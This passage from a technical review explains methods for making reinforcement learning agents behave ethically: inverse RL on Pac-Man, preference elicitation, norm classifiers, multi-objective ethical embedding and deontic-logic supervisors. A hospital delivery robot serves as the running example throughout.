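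The test was the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. After eating a special capsule, the player can eat the ghosts for extra points. Noothigattu and colleagues treated eating ghosts as wrong and gave the agent 100 demonstrations of play that avoided it. As a check, they also ran the inverse method on 100 demonstrations of ordinary play. Only the relative sizes of the learnt weights matter:

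| Event | Game's reward | Weight learnt from ordinary play | Weight learnt from ghost-sparing play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.44 | +2.84 |
| Winning the game | +500 | +138.80 | +55.07 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | +282.49 | −970.59 |
| Losing to a ghost | −500 | −949.17 | −234.34 |

The last column shows a strong aversion to eating ghosts, but the check on ordinary play shows that such weights need careful interpretation. The weights from that check lead to almost the same best play as the game's real rewards, even though they make eating a ghost worth about twice as much as winning, when in the game it is worth less than half as much. Inverse reinforcement learning can reproduce what a demonstrator does without recovering how much each thing matters to them.

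Over 100 games, the task policy scored an average of 1,676 points out of a possible 2,170 or so. The policy learnt from demonstrations averaged 1,269 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. The highest possible score without eating ghosts is about 1,370, so this policy fell only about 100 points short of it.

When Noothigattu and colleagues varied λ, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly. It ate many ghosts with λ at 0.215 or below and almost none with λ above 0.22. At moderate values above 0.22, the orchestrator used the task policy while the ghosts were dangerous and switched to the learnt policy whenever one could be eaten, which is sensible because the agent can only break the restriction then. But a designer who chose λ = 0.2 as a reasonable compromise would have got an agent that ignored the restriction almost entirely.

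Noothigattu and colleagues argue that the agent shouldn't always follow the learnt policy, because demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at the task itself, and demonstrations may be missing for dangerous or tedious situations. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018), a longer version of the work, they explain that they kept the policies separate, rather than adding the two rewards together, so that an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. That is useful, but it doesn't explain why the policy chooses a particular move.

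The demonstrator here was also a program. The researchers trained it with a 1,000-point penalty for eating ghosts and made it act at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. Later researchers gave Pac-Man the same restriction as an explicit rule. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that the learnt reward mixes moral penalties with game points.

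### Asking people about trade-offs

Real demonstrators would probably disagree about how to behave. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) learn a separate reward from each demonstrator, then ask a person questions to find out how much weight to give each reward.

To learn each reward, they train two networks against each other. One tries to tell the demonstrations from the agent's behaviour, and the other controls the agent and tries to make its behaviour indistinguishable from them. The first network supplies the reward function. MORAL then keeps a probability for every possible set of weights, all equally likely at the start, and repeats three steps:

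1. It trains the agent with PPO on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the average of the weights it currently considers possible.
2. It shows a person two examples of the agent's behaviour and asks which is better.
3. It raises the probability of weights that would have predicted the answer and lowers the rest.

The third step uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into choice probabilities. If the weighted rewards of two examples are A and B, the chance that the person prefers the first is e^A / (e^A + e^B). This chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, and a large difference makes the choice almost certain.

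Suppose the hospital has learnt one reward for speed and one for quiet. The short route scores 2 for speed and 0 for quiet, and the long route scores 1 and 2. For simplicity, the program considers only two possible sets of weights, each with a probability of one half:

| Weights (speed, quiet) | Short route | Long route | Chance of preferring the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 40% |
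| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 80% |

If a nurse says the long route is better, the probability of the second set rises from one half to two thirds. A second such answer raises it to about 80%. To keep the number of questions down, MORAL picks pairs for which either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights.

Peschl and colleagues first tested this in a simulated emergency. The agent had 75 steps to use a fire extinguisher and escort six lost people to safety. Its task reward covered only the extinguisher, and it learnt about helping people from 50 demonstrations. The simulated person answering the questions always preferred the example in which the agent saved more people, breaking ties by time spent at the extinguisher. After 10 questions the agent consistently saved everyone, and after 25 it also used the remaining time well.

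In a larger world, the agent could deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and had to avoid breaking vases. The simulated person wanted a particular balance between the three tasks, and MORAL could adapt the agent to various balances. Programs again supplied the demonstrations and the answers. A real person would be less consistent, and learning their preferences might take more than 25 questions.

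### A children's comic as a moral teacher

Demonstrations rarely show how important it is to avoid an action, and people usually have to produce new ones for each task. Asking more questions doesn't fix either problem. *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) avoids both by using the American children's comic *Goofus & Gallant*. Goofus always behaves badly and Gallant always behaves well, so the comic's examples are already labeled as right or wrong.

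An earlier project had trained language models on the comic's text to classify descriptions of behaviour as normative, meaning in line with social expectations, or not. The classifier was up to 90% accurate on the comic, and 83% and 85% accurate on two other collections of text without further training. Al Nahian and colleagues used its output as a second reward for a neural-network agent. For each action the agent considers, the classifier scores how normative a sentence describing that action sounds.

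The simplest way to use this score is to add it to the task reward, but the two are hard to balance. If the moral part is too small, the agent ignores it, and if it is too large, the agent may never finish the task. The researchers had more success with policy shaping, in which the agent learns from the task reward and the classifier then re-ranks its actions at every step.

The researchers tested the agents in three text-based worlds. In one, the agent is a superhero who has to stop a bank robbery. The quickest way is to beat an informant and shoot the robber. A longer way is to do the informant a favour and persuade the robber to surrender. The task reward alone favours the violent route. Although the comic used to train the classifier contains no bank robberies, agents with the classifier took more normative and altruistic actions overall than agents trained only on their tasks.

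The classifier evaluates descriptions of actions, so the wording matters. "He took the shorter way to the patient" and "He woke the whole ward" could describe the same trip. To reduce their own influence, the researchers had 50 online workers describe how someone in the agent's role would perform each action. This was a sensible precaution, but the method still depends heavily on people describing actions fairly.

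The comic also shows how a model child behaved in Western society when it was drawn. Al Nahian and colleagues accept this and describe their aim as conforming to the norms of a particular group. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), which describes the classifier, suggests that other societies could use similar material of their own if they can find it.

### Learning the values of a whole society

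Even within one society, people give different weight to the same values. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) look for groups of people with similar priorities and train a policy for each group.

The method separates what a value means from how much it matters. Two drivers might agree that one journey was safer and the other more comfortable, but disagree about which was better. The program therefore asks each person which of two examples better serves each value, and which they prefer overall. It learns a reward function for each value, shared by everyone, from the first kind of answer, and a set of weights for each group from the second. It alternates between assigning people to the group whose weights best predict their answers and adjusting the rewards and weights to fit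 those answers. A version of Q-learning that takes the weights as an input then produces the policies.

The researchers tested this with simulated people in two simulated worlds. Firefighters had to balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what, and a car had to balance reaching its destination against safety and comfort.

| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated people | 15 | 28 |
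| Different sets of priorities among them | 5 | 14 |
| Groups the program found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Overall preferences it predicted correctly | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| The same for an earlier method | 92.2% | 89.0% |

The program described the simulated drivers quite well using far fewer groups than there were sets of priorities. It was less reliable at learning what the values meant. In the car world, it correctly predicted 89% of comparisons about reaching the destination and 88% of those about safety, but only 75% of those about comfort. It also used many more answers than MORAL's 25. Each simulated driver supplied 400 before the main training began, and the program could request more after that.

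The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means, and the simulated people were designed to share one definition of each. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give medicine as a field where such agreement exists. Agreement is harder to find on a value like fairness, because people often argue about which outcome is fair. The researchers suggest allowing different definitions for different people in future work.

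### When people disagree with the theory

A different difficulty in *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is that people may reject the theory the agent is supposed to follow. The paper describes a component that takes over from a self-driving car's usual software when braking can't prevent a collision. The component can keep the car going straight or make it swerve left or right.

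Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, and described each to the network with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. A codebook gave the utilitarian answer, which was the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties, and a "Kantian" answer, which was always to keep going straight. The agent learnt the Kantian answer reliably, but the researchers treat this only as a check that the training worked, since a program that ignored the scenario could have done just as well.

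For the main experiment, two people with no formal training in ethics compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. A reward model learnt their preferences, again through the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent trained with PPO on a reward weighted 70% towards this model and 30% towards basic safety rules. After two million steps, it chose the utilitarian action in 42.5% of the test scenarios. Without the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

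Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the agent faithfully learnt this preference. A training fault could also explain the result. The trained agent never swerved left, although that was the utilitarian answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so always swerving left would have scored 50%. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why an agent would swerve right but never left. When the researchers analysed the rewards, they also found that the model had overfitted to noise in the human preferences. With only two raters, the experiment can't show whether the agent's behaviour reflects a common moral intuition, a personal one or a training fault.

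The 90.3% should also be read cautiously because it is a peak value and the agent without human feedback learnt from a reward designed for the task. The result shows that a network can learn to count casualties. Whether the other agent's 42.5% is a moral failure depends on whether the codebook or the raters had the better answer.

### Whose ethics?

All these methods replace the designer's judgement with somebody else's, at least in part. In the first version of their review, Vishwanath and colleagues recorded who decides what counts as ethical, where they could identify someone:

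| Who decides | Papers | The reviewers' concern |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, developer or researcher | 4 | Values are hard to translate into code |
| Expert or demonstrator | 3 | The expert should know about competing ethical views |
| Human-machine team | 3 | People need to find out what the machine has learnt |
| User of the system | 2 | Too much customisation may make it troublesome to use |
| Cooperative person | 2 | People need to find out what the machine has learnt |

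These categories can understate the designer's influence. The reviewers list the work of Noothigattu and colleagues under experts and demonstrators, but the demonstrator was a program that the researchers had made to avoid eating ghosts. Designers also choose the features that inverse reinforcement learning can use, the people who answer the questions and the value of λ. Vishwanath and colleagues ask researchers to report such assumptions, because others who build on the work may otherwise repeat its biases without noticing.

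### Common conduct and right conduct

The most serious objection to learning from people is that what they commonly do may be wrong. If the night nurses usually cut through the ward because they are short of time, ethics shaping will reward the robot for doing the same, even though this wakes patients. Knoks and Slavkovik complain that researchers often let people train an agent without asking whether the training process is appropriate or the information suitable. They add that the agent can't properly justify its decisions afterwards and can only report that it maximised the reward.

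Wu and Lin have a partial answer. Their method changes the reward only for actions that people take very often or almost never, so it ignores questions on which conduct is divided. They also intend it only for basic norms that hold whatever a person's goal is, such as helping the injured. These limits protect the agent from the bad habits of a minority, but they don't help when nearly everyone is doing wrong. The method also treats any sufficiently rare action as unethical, even a harmless or unusually generous one.

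Another answer is to learn from people's judgements instead of their conduct. A nurse who cuts through the ward may still say, when asked, that going round is better. MORAL's questions and the comic's labels both rely on such judgements, so the objection applies less to them. Judgements can be mistaken too. If the raters in the collision scenarios really did prefer self-sacrifice to saving more lives, a utilitarian would say they were wrong. But their answers might equally be evidence against strict utilitarianism, since philosophers regularly test theories against judgements about cases. Scoring the agent against one theory can't show which reading is right.

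Al Nahian and colleagues avoid the objection by claiming only that an agent following a group's norms will be predictable and acceptable to that group, which is useful in a hospital whether or not the norms are correct. This seems a reasonable aim for everyday manners, but a much weaker one for questions on which the group itself may be unjust.

Learning separate priorities for each group at least keeps the majority's view from replacing everyone else's. It works best where each person has their own agent. In a shared ward, nurses might give more weight to speed and patients to sleep, but the robot can take only one route at a time. Someone has to decide which group's weights it uses, and Peschl and colleagues accept that no technical method can settle which values an agent should have.

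## Making ethics a separate objective that comes first

Once a hospital has decided that patients' sleep matters more than speed, the builder still has to get the robot to act on that decision. With the original rewards, a penalty of more than 3 points for waking a patient makes the robot take the long route. Suppose the hospital later deducts 2 points per step instead of 1 because deliveries are running late. The short route is now worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the long one 10 − 10 = 0, so the penalty has to exceed 6. A penalty of 4 is no longer enough, and the robot goes back to waking the patient even though the hospital still considers sleep more important than speed.

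Some researchers avoid this by treating the task and the ethics as separate objectives. They decide which takes priority, then work out the numbers that will make the robot follow that priority.

### Two rewards instead of one

A multi-objective MDP has the same states, actions and probabilities as an ordinary MDP, but at each step the agent receives a list of rewards, one for each objective. The value of a policy is then a list of expected returns. Suppose the hospital robot's ethical reward is −1 for waking a patient and 0 otherwise:

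| | Short route (task, ethics) | Long route (task, ethics) |
|---|---|---|
| Each step costs 1 | 8, −1 | 5, 0 |
| Each step costs 2 | 6, −1 | 0, 0 |

Neither route is better on both objectives, so the lists alone don't settle which to take. The commonest way to settle it is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation:

value = task return + *w* × ethical return

Here *w* acts as the hand-set penalty did and has the same weakness, since it must exceed 3 in the top row and 6 in the bottom row. A lexicographic priority compares the ethical returns first and uses the task returns only to break a tie, so it selects the long route in both rows.

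Vamplew and colleagues made the general case for a multi-objective approach in 2018, in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*. They warned that under a weighted sum, the relative scale of the rewards heavily influences what the agent learns, as happens when the hospital doubles the penalty for a step. Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the approach also suits societies whose members hold conflicting values. Knoks and Slavkovik consider it sensible to treat morality as a further goal with its own reward function, but they find the idea very general. By itself, it doesn't specify which goal should take priority.

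A designer can build the priority into the learning algorithm. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) describes a DQN that learnt to drive on multi-lane roads and through intersections, giving way and changing lanes according to traffic rules. It was trained with an adapted form of thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, in which the agent treats an objective as satisfied once its value reaches a set threshold, then uses the next objective to choose among the remaining actions. The drawback is that training such an agent requires this specialised algorithm.

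### Ethical embedding

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, calculate rewards that will lead an ordinary, unmodified learning algorithm to put ethics first. They call this ethical embedding. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, also explain where the ethical rewards come from.

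They define a moral value, such as civility, as a set of norms that prohibit, permit or oblige particular actions, together with a score between −1 and 1 for how blameworthy or praiseworthy each action is. The definition includes both because some actions, such as giving to charity, are supererogatory, meaning good but not required. The agent loses 1 point for every norm it breaks and gains the score of every praiseworthy action it takes. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted earn 0, so that the rewards don't restrict the agent more than the norms do.

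The method then goes as follows:

1. The designer gives the agent an individual reward, R₀, for its task and an ethical reward, Rₑ, which adds up the penalties and the praise.
2. The designer defines the target. A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as any policy could. It is ethical-optimal if, in addition, no other ethical policy has a higher task return.
3. A program computes the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of positive weights, along with their returns.
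4. It picks out the policy in the hull with the highest ethical return, and the runner-up.
5. It calculates the weight *w* at which these two policies tie. The designer sets the weight slightly higher and trains the agent on R₀ + *w*Rₑ.

Comparing the winner with the runner-up is enough, because a weight that beats the runner-up also beats every less ethical policy in the hull.

Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors proved that a suitable weight always exists if the MDP is finite and has at least one ethical policy. With that weight, every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. The proof starts from a single unethical policy that does better at the task. The ethical-optimal policy overtakes it once

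*w* > (task return given up) / (ethical return gained)

For the hospital robot, this ratio is 3 / 1 = 3 with the original step cost and 6 / 1 = 6 with the doubled one. A finite MDP has only finitely many policies that assign one fixed action to each state, so a designer could in principle calculate the ratio for every unethical policy of this kind and choose a weight above the largest. With infinitely many policies, the ratios might grow without limit, and then no weight would be large enough.

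The theorem applies to the optimal policy, which Q-learning reaches only after enough training. Until then, the agent can break any norm and only receives a lower reward for it. The theorem also takes the ethical rewards as given, so if the designer forgot to prohibit something, the agent may do it even though the theorem holds.

### The public civility game

Both papers test the method on a small game about litter. Two agents walk to their destinations, and rubbish blocks the way of the one on the left. This agent can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit the other agent, or take it to a bin, which takes longer. It receives 20 points at its destination and −1 at every other step. In the 2021 version, the ethical reward is −10 for hitting the other agent and +10 for using the bin. Three policies matter:

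| Policy | Task return | Penalties | Praise | Best if the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish anywhere | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Throw it aside without hitting anyone | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The binning policy ties with the runner-up when the weight is (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.7. With the weight set at 0.71, a tabular Q-learning agent learnt to use the bin, but gave up almost nine tenths of the task return it could have had. A weight of 0.5 would have produced an agent that obeys the norm but litters.

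In the 2022 version, the ethical rewards are only −1 and +1, which raises the threshold for the weight from 0.7 to 7. The paper's description of the training still gives the weight as 0.71, which under the smaller rewards would produce an agent that throws rubbish at people. This appears to be a copying error rather than a failed experiment, because the ethical return it reports, 2.4, also belongs to the earlier version.

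The game confirms that the calculation works, but it can't show whether the definition of an ethical policy is good. There are two reasons to doubt that it is.

The theorem's condition is stronger than the maxim "ought implies can", to which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare it. Suppose the hospital robot earns 1 point of praise for each thirsty patient it brings water to, and can reach two of them only by waking a third. The robot can do its duty by not waking anyone, but it can't collect all the available praise without breaking a norm. No policy therefore counts as ethical, and the theorem doesn't apply. If the hospital trained the robot anyway with a large ethical weight, the robot would wake the third patient, because it would gain 2 points of praise for a penalty of 1.

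The definition is also too strict. Supererogatory actions are optional, yet an ethical policy has to include as many of them as possible before the task is considered at all. If bringing water always earned praise, the robot would keep bringing it as long as anyone was thirsty, however much this delayed the medicine. In practice, a designer would have to use praise sparingly. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may seem too restrictive, but say that the guarantee requires it.

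### Ranking several values

Civility is a single value, and most decisions involve more than one. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to a value system, defined as a set of values ranked from most to least preferred. The agent's own task is one of these values, called "achievement". It may outrank some of the others but never come first, on the principle that the end doesn't justify the means.

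They prove that, in a finite multi-objective MDP, a designer can turn any ranking of values into weights. The proof starts with the two lowest values. The designer finds a weight large enough to put the higher one first, as in the civility game, and merges the two into one reward. The designer then finds a weight that puts the next value ahead of the merged reward, and repeats this step up to the top of the ranking. In practice, the program computes the relevant part of the convex hull, sorts its policies by the ranking and uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find weights that make the top-ranked policy optimal.

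Their example is a self-driving car in a gridworld with bumpy areas and two pedestrians who move partly at random. Safety ranks first, then comfort, then achievement. The car gains 14 points for arriving, loses 1 for each step before that, and loses 10 for hitting a pedestrian or a bump. The program found 14 policies in the hull. The one that only maximises achievement has a task return of 10 but loses 27.5 points on safety and comfort together. A tabular Q-learning agent learnt the top-ranked policy, which has a task return of 6 and loses no points on safety or comfort.

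The weights that produced this behaviour were 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. This is the reverse of the ranking, so the weights don't show what the car's designers cared about most. A low weight is enough for safety because the 10-point penalty is already large compared with the few steps the car could save.

The weights also need not be the smallest that work, although the researchers wanted the smallest. Their program minimises the well-behaved car's total weighted reward, but that total is 6 whatever the weights on comfort and safety, because this car is never penalised on either.

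The main practical limit is computing time. To measure it, the researchers used an artificial world called WalkRoom, a grid with one dimension for each objective, in which moving along a dimension costs points on that objective. With seven squares in each dimension, the average times were:

| Objectives | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
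| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each extra objective also multiplies the number of states by seven, so adding a value to a world of fixed size would increase the running time less than it does in the table. Almost every configuration with more than seven objectives took over ten hours. Computing the convex hull takes nearly all of that time. Sorting the policies and finding the weights took about a hundredth of a second in the largest case shown, so a designer who wants to rank the same values differently can get new weights almost immediately.

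In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) return to a vehicle with the values of safety, achievement and comfort, and show that the ethical behaviour it learns depends on how those values are ordered.

### Several agents and neural networks

By the time the program has found the weights, it has also found the ethical policy. Agents may still need to learn that policy from the rewards, because the designer of an environment may not control the agents that learn in it. If the rewards make ethical behaviour the best policy, an agent built by somebody else should learn it too, provided its algorithm can find the best policy.

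Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2023) extended ethical embedding to several agents, with a guarantee that they all learn to put a shared ethical objective before their individual ones. Roselló-Marín and colleagues (2022) also used the idea of putting ethics first to train a survey assistant to respect the user it is questioning.

The exact method becomes unusable in large environments. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, replace it with neural networks and a search. They first train the agents with a version of PPO that has the ethical priority built in, and use the result as a reference for how ethical the group can be. They then search a range for a weight that leads ordinary agents to behave about as ethically. At each step, they train new agents on the weighted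 sum using the weight in the middle of the range, compare their ethical return with the reference, and discard the half of the range that the result rules out. They stop when the range is narrow.

They tested it on the Ethical Gathering Game, in which five agents collect apples for 500 steps and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents pick up an apple in 85% of attempts and inefficient ones in 15%, so the inefficient ones depend on apples that others put in a donation box. An agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each apple it donates and each step below the survival threshold. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple and −1 for taking one from the box without needing it. The game has more than 10⁶⁴ states.

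| | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical weight found | 2.5 | 1.72 |
| Everyone survived, with this weight | 100% | 98% |
| Everyone survived, with no ethical reward | 10% | 66% |

The agents in the top survival row each learnt independently with PPO, with no shared training to coordinate them. The efficient agents donated their surplus, and agents took apples from the box only when they had too few.

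The weakest agent, however, did worse than its survival suggests. In the version with four efficient agents, the inefficient one had an average task return of −18.1, against −7.9 under the reference policy. It usually reached 40 apples, but probably spent longer below that number. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues judge a weight by the ethical return of the whole group, to within 4 points, so their test can miss a loss to one member.

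In the experiments, weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' task returns and brought little ethical improvement, so a designer shouldn't choose a very large weight even though the theorem allows it. Finding a better weight took seven training runs for each version of the game.

The proof no longer applies at this scale, because neural networks may not find the best policy and a group of agents may not have a single best one. The researchers aim instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. They require that at least one equilibrium of the new environment be ethical, so the agents could still settle into an unethical one.

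### When the right order depends on the situation

Under a fixed ranking, an agent gives up any amount of a lower value for the smallest gain in a higher one. That suits the hospital robot on a routine night, but a robot that puts patients' sleep first will still take the longer route when the medicine is for someone in cardiac arrest. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues note that medical ethicists regard their four main principles (autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice) as equally important at the outset, but commonly put some before others depending on the application.

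A designer can handle some of this within the ranking. The ethical reward depends on the state as well as the action, so the penalty for waking a patient could apply only when there is no emergency. But then someone has to foresee each exception, and that difficulty led other researchers to have agents learn from people. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues also exclude real moral dilemmas. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, they reason that if there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would.

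Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin (2023) study dilemmas in *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences*. Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in their survey *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, describe the method as learning to recognise ethical dilemmas and resolving them with people's preferences in the context at hand. In the hospital, staff might prefer quiet when the delivery is routine and speed when it is urgent. The robot would apply whichever preference fitted the case, so nobody would have to rank the two values once and for all.

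An example from the same survey shows how changing a passenger's preferences can change what a self-driving car does. The car is approaching a speed bump. Its passenger has a bad back and is in no hurry, and so gives speed a weight of 0.1, saving money 0.5 and comfort 0.4. Braking scores −0.4 on speed, 0.4 on saving money and 2.1 on comfort, while accelerating scores 5, −0.2 and −1. The weighted sums are 1 for braking and 0 for accelerating, so the car brakes. If the passenger had an emergency and changed the weights to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the sums would be −0.07 for braking and 3.88 for accelerating, so the car would accelerate.

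Some multi-objective agents can respond to such a change without retraining, because their neural networks take the weights as an input and were trained on many different sets of weights. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) also propose adjusting preferences dynamically to suit different people's needs.

These methods address the criticism of rigidity but weaken the assurance that ethics comes first. A passenger with both a bad back and an emergency can reasonably decide which matters more. The same doesn't apply to a pedestrian's safety, or to a patient's sleep when a hurried nurse sets the weights, because someone other than the user is affected. Deschamps and colleagues point out that a user's preferences may be incompatible with the norms an agent ought to follow. They classify ethical embedding as a method for following norms and the contextual method as user-centred.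 A hospital would want both, so that staff could choose between speed and quiet in an emergency but could not switch off a patient's protection for convenience. That requires deciding which values users may reorder, and a weighted sum, which cannot represent every reasonable compromise, may not be able to express that decision.

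## Constraining the learner with stated norms

A hospital can write that decision down as rules. It can forbid the robot to wake patients, allow an exception for emergencies, and specify who may change the rule or the exception. Researchers who favour this approach state the norms separately from the task, in a form that a person can read and a program can reason with.

Anyone who knows the notation can inspect a list of norms, whereas a table of Q-values reveals little about what the robot will refuse to do. A list is also easier to change, because an agent that checks it before acting can follow a new rule at once, while a designer who has built a rule into the reward must retrain the agent to alter it. The robot can also explain its choice by citing the rule that the short route would have broken. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) argues that logical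 obligations make trade-offs more transparent than rewards do. It offers one algorithm that checks whether a trained agent has the right obligations and another that modifies a policy to meet them.

### A supervisor that filters actions

In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) placed a "normative supervisor" between a trained agent and its actions. The agent learns its task by Q-learning, with no ethical reward. Before each step, the supervisor removes the available actions that the norms forbid. The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value.

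The supervisor uses defeasible deontic logic. Deontic logic deals with obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and "defeasible" means that further information can overturn a conclusion. To prove that an action is forbidden, the supervisor first looks for a rule against it, then for rules that support the opposite conclusion. The prohibition stands if each opposing rule either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger one. The designer states which rules are stronger.

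The program also needs rules that connect general terms with particular actions. "Do not wake patients" doesn't mention doors or corridors, so the designer has to add that entering the ward while someone is asleep counts as waking a patient. The program needs this rule to conclude that the robot may not enter the ward now.

If the norms forbid every action, the supervisor selects the lesser evil. It treats each action in turn as obligatory and scores it by the number of rules that still apply minus the number that this assumption overturns. It keeps the action with the highest score and uses the Q-values to break ties. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who preferred the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

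### The hospital robot with its long route blocked

Suppose a broken lift blocks the hospital robot's long route, so the robot can only enter the ward or wait. If the only norm is not to wake patients, the supervisor rules out entering the ward, and the robot waits until somebody repairs the lift, even if a patient urgently needs the medicine.

The hospital might then add a norm against delaying urgent medicine, so that both actions break a norm. Entering the ward overturns one rule and leaves the other in force, which gives a score of 1 − 1 = 0, and waiting also scores 0. Because the scores are tied, the robot chooses the action with the higher Q-value, which is entering the ward (8) rather than waiting one step first (7).

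A third norm, that robots must keep out of wards at night, reverses the result:

| Norms in force | Score for entering | Score for waiting | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't wake patients; don't delay urgent medicine | 0 | 0 | Enters the ward |
| The same, plus keep out of wards at night | −1 | 1 | Waits |

This reversal is hard to defend if the hospital wrote the third norm only to protect patients' sleep, because then nothing morally important has changed. The score weights all rules equally, so splitting one concern into two rules doubles its weight. The hospital would do better to state in advance that delivering urgent medicine overrides the other norms. The supervisor would then find an action that complies without needing to count anything.

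### Vegan Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts is wrong, which earlier researchers had taught by demonstration. They called it "vegan" Pac-Man, and also tried a "vegetarian" version that protects only the blue ghost. The agent had trained on 250 games to score as highly as possible, which includes eating ghosts. It then played 1,000 games under each set of norms:

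| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Don't eat the blue ghost | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, none of them blue |
| Eat no ghosts and keep off the capsules | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts and keep away from the areas around the capsules | 0% | −175 | 0 |

With a single norm, the agent ate almost no ghosts and won about as often as it did without the norm. The agent trained on demonstrations did about as well, eating 0.03 ghosts per game and scoring slightly higher.

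The supervisor records every situation in which it finds no permitted action. In these records, nearly all the violations happened when scared ghosts blocked both ends of a passage. The researchers proved that only this trap and one similar one can force the agent to break the norm. The supervisor checks one step at a time, so it can't keep the agent out of such traps.

The last two rows of the table show what happened when the researchers added more rules to prevent the problem. Ghosts become edible only after Pac-Man eats a capsule, so an agent that avoids capsules will never eat a ghost. The wider ban made winning impossible because it also covered some of the dots. The narrower ban left the game winnable, but the agent's Q-values didn't reflect the supervisor's restrictions. The direction with the highest Q-value was still one that the supervisor had blocked, and the next best action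 was sometimes to stand still until a ghost arrived. The hospital robot could get stuck outside the ward door in the same way.

The researchers also tested a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that arises once another is broken. A standard example in philosophy is that Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Their version required Pac-Man to stand still if it ate a ghost. With this duty added, the supervisor recommended only standing still in one recorded trap where every option broke the vegan norm, because moving east or west would have broken the new duty as well.

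The logical reasoning took about a millisecond per step, but Neufeld and colleagues expect delays to matter with more norms or larger environments. The approach doesn't depend on their particular logic. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) encodes the same game in answer-set programming, a form of logic programming, and compares the results with the supervisor's.

A designer can use norms during training so that the agent learns to plan around them. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), the supervisor punishes violations while the agent learns, and compliance is a separate objective. The paper reports that the punishments work whatever their size. But running a theorem prover at every step of training is slow, and this version doesn't handle norms about time, such as deadlines.

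### Restraining bolts

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, had already found a way to train an agent on rules about time. They named it after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. An authority, such as the hospital, writes its requirements in a temporal logic, which can express that something must always hold, must happen eventually, or must hold until something else happens. The agent earns an extra reward for satisfying them. The requirements can refer to facts that the agent's own description of the world leaves out. For example, the hospital's rules might refer to who is asleep even though the robot tracks only its position.

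Such rules often depend on past events, which an MDP can't take into account unless the state includes them. A program therefore converts each rule into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress through the events the rule mentions. For the rule "after waking a patient, alert a nurse before leaving the ward", the automaton needs to record whether the robot has woken a patient and not yet alerted a nurse. Once this record is added to the state, ordinary Q-learning can learn a policy that takes it into account.

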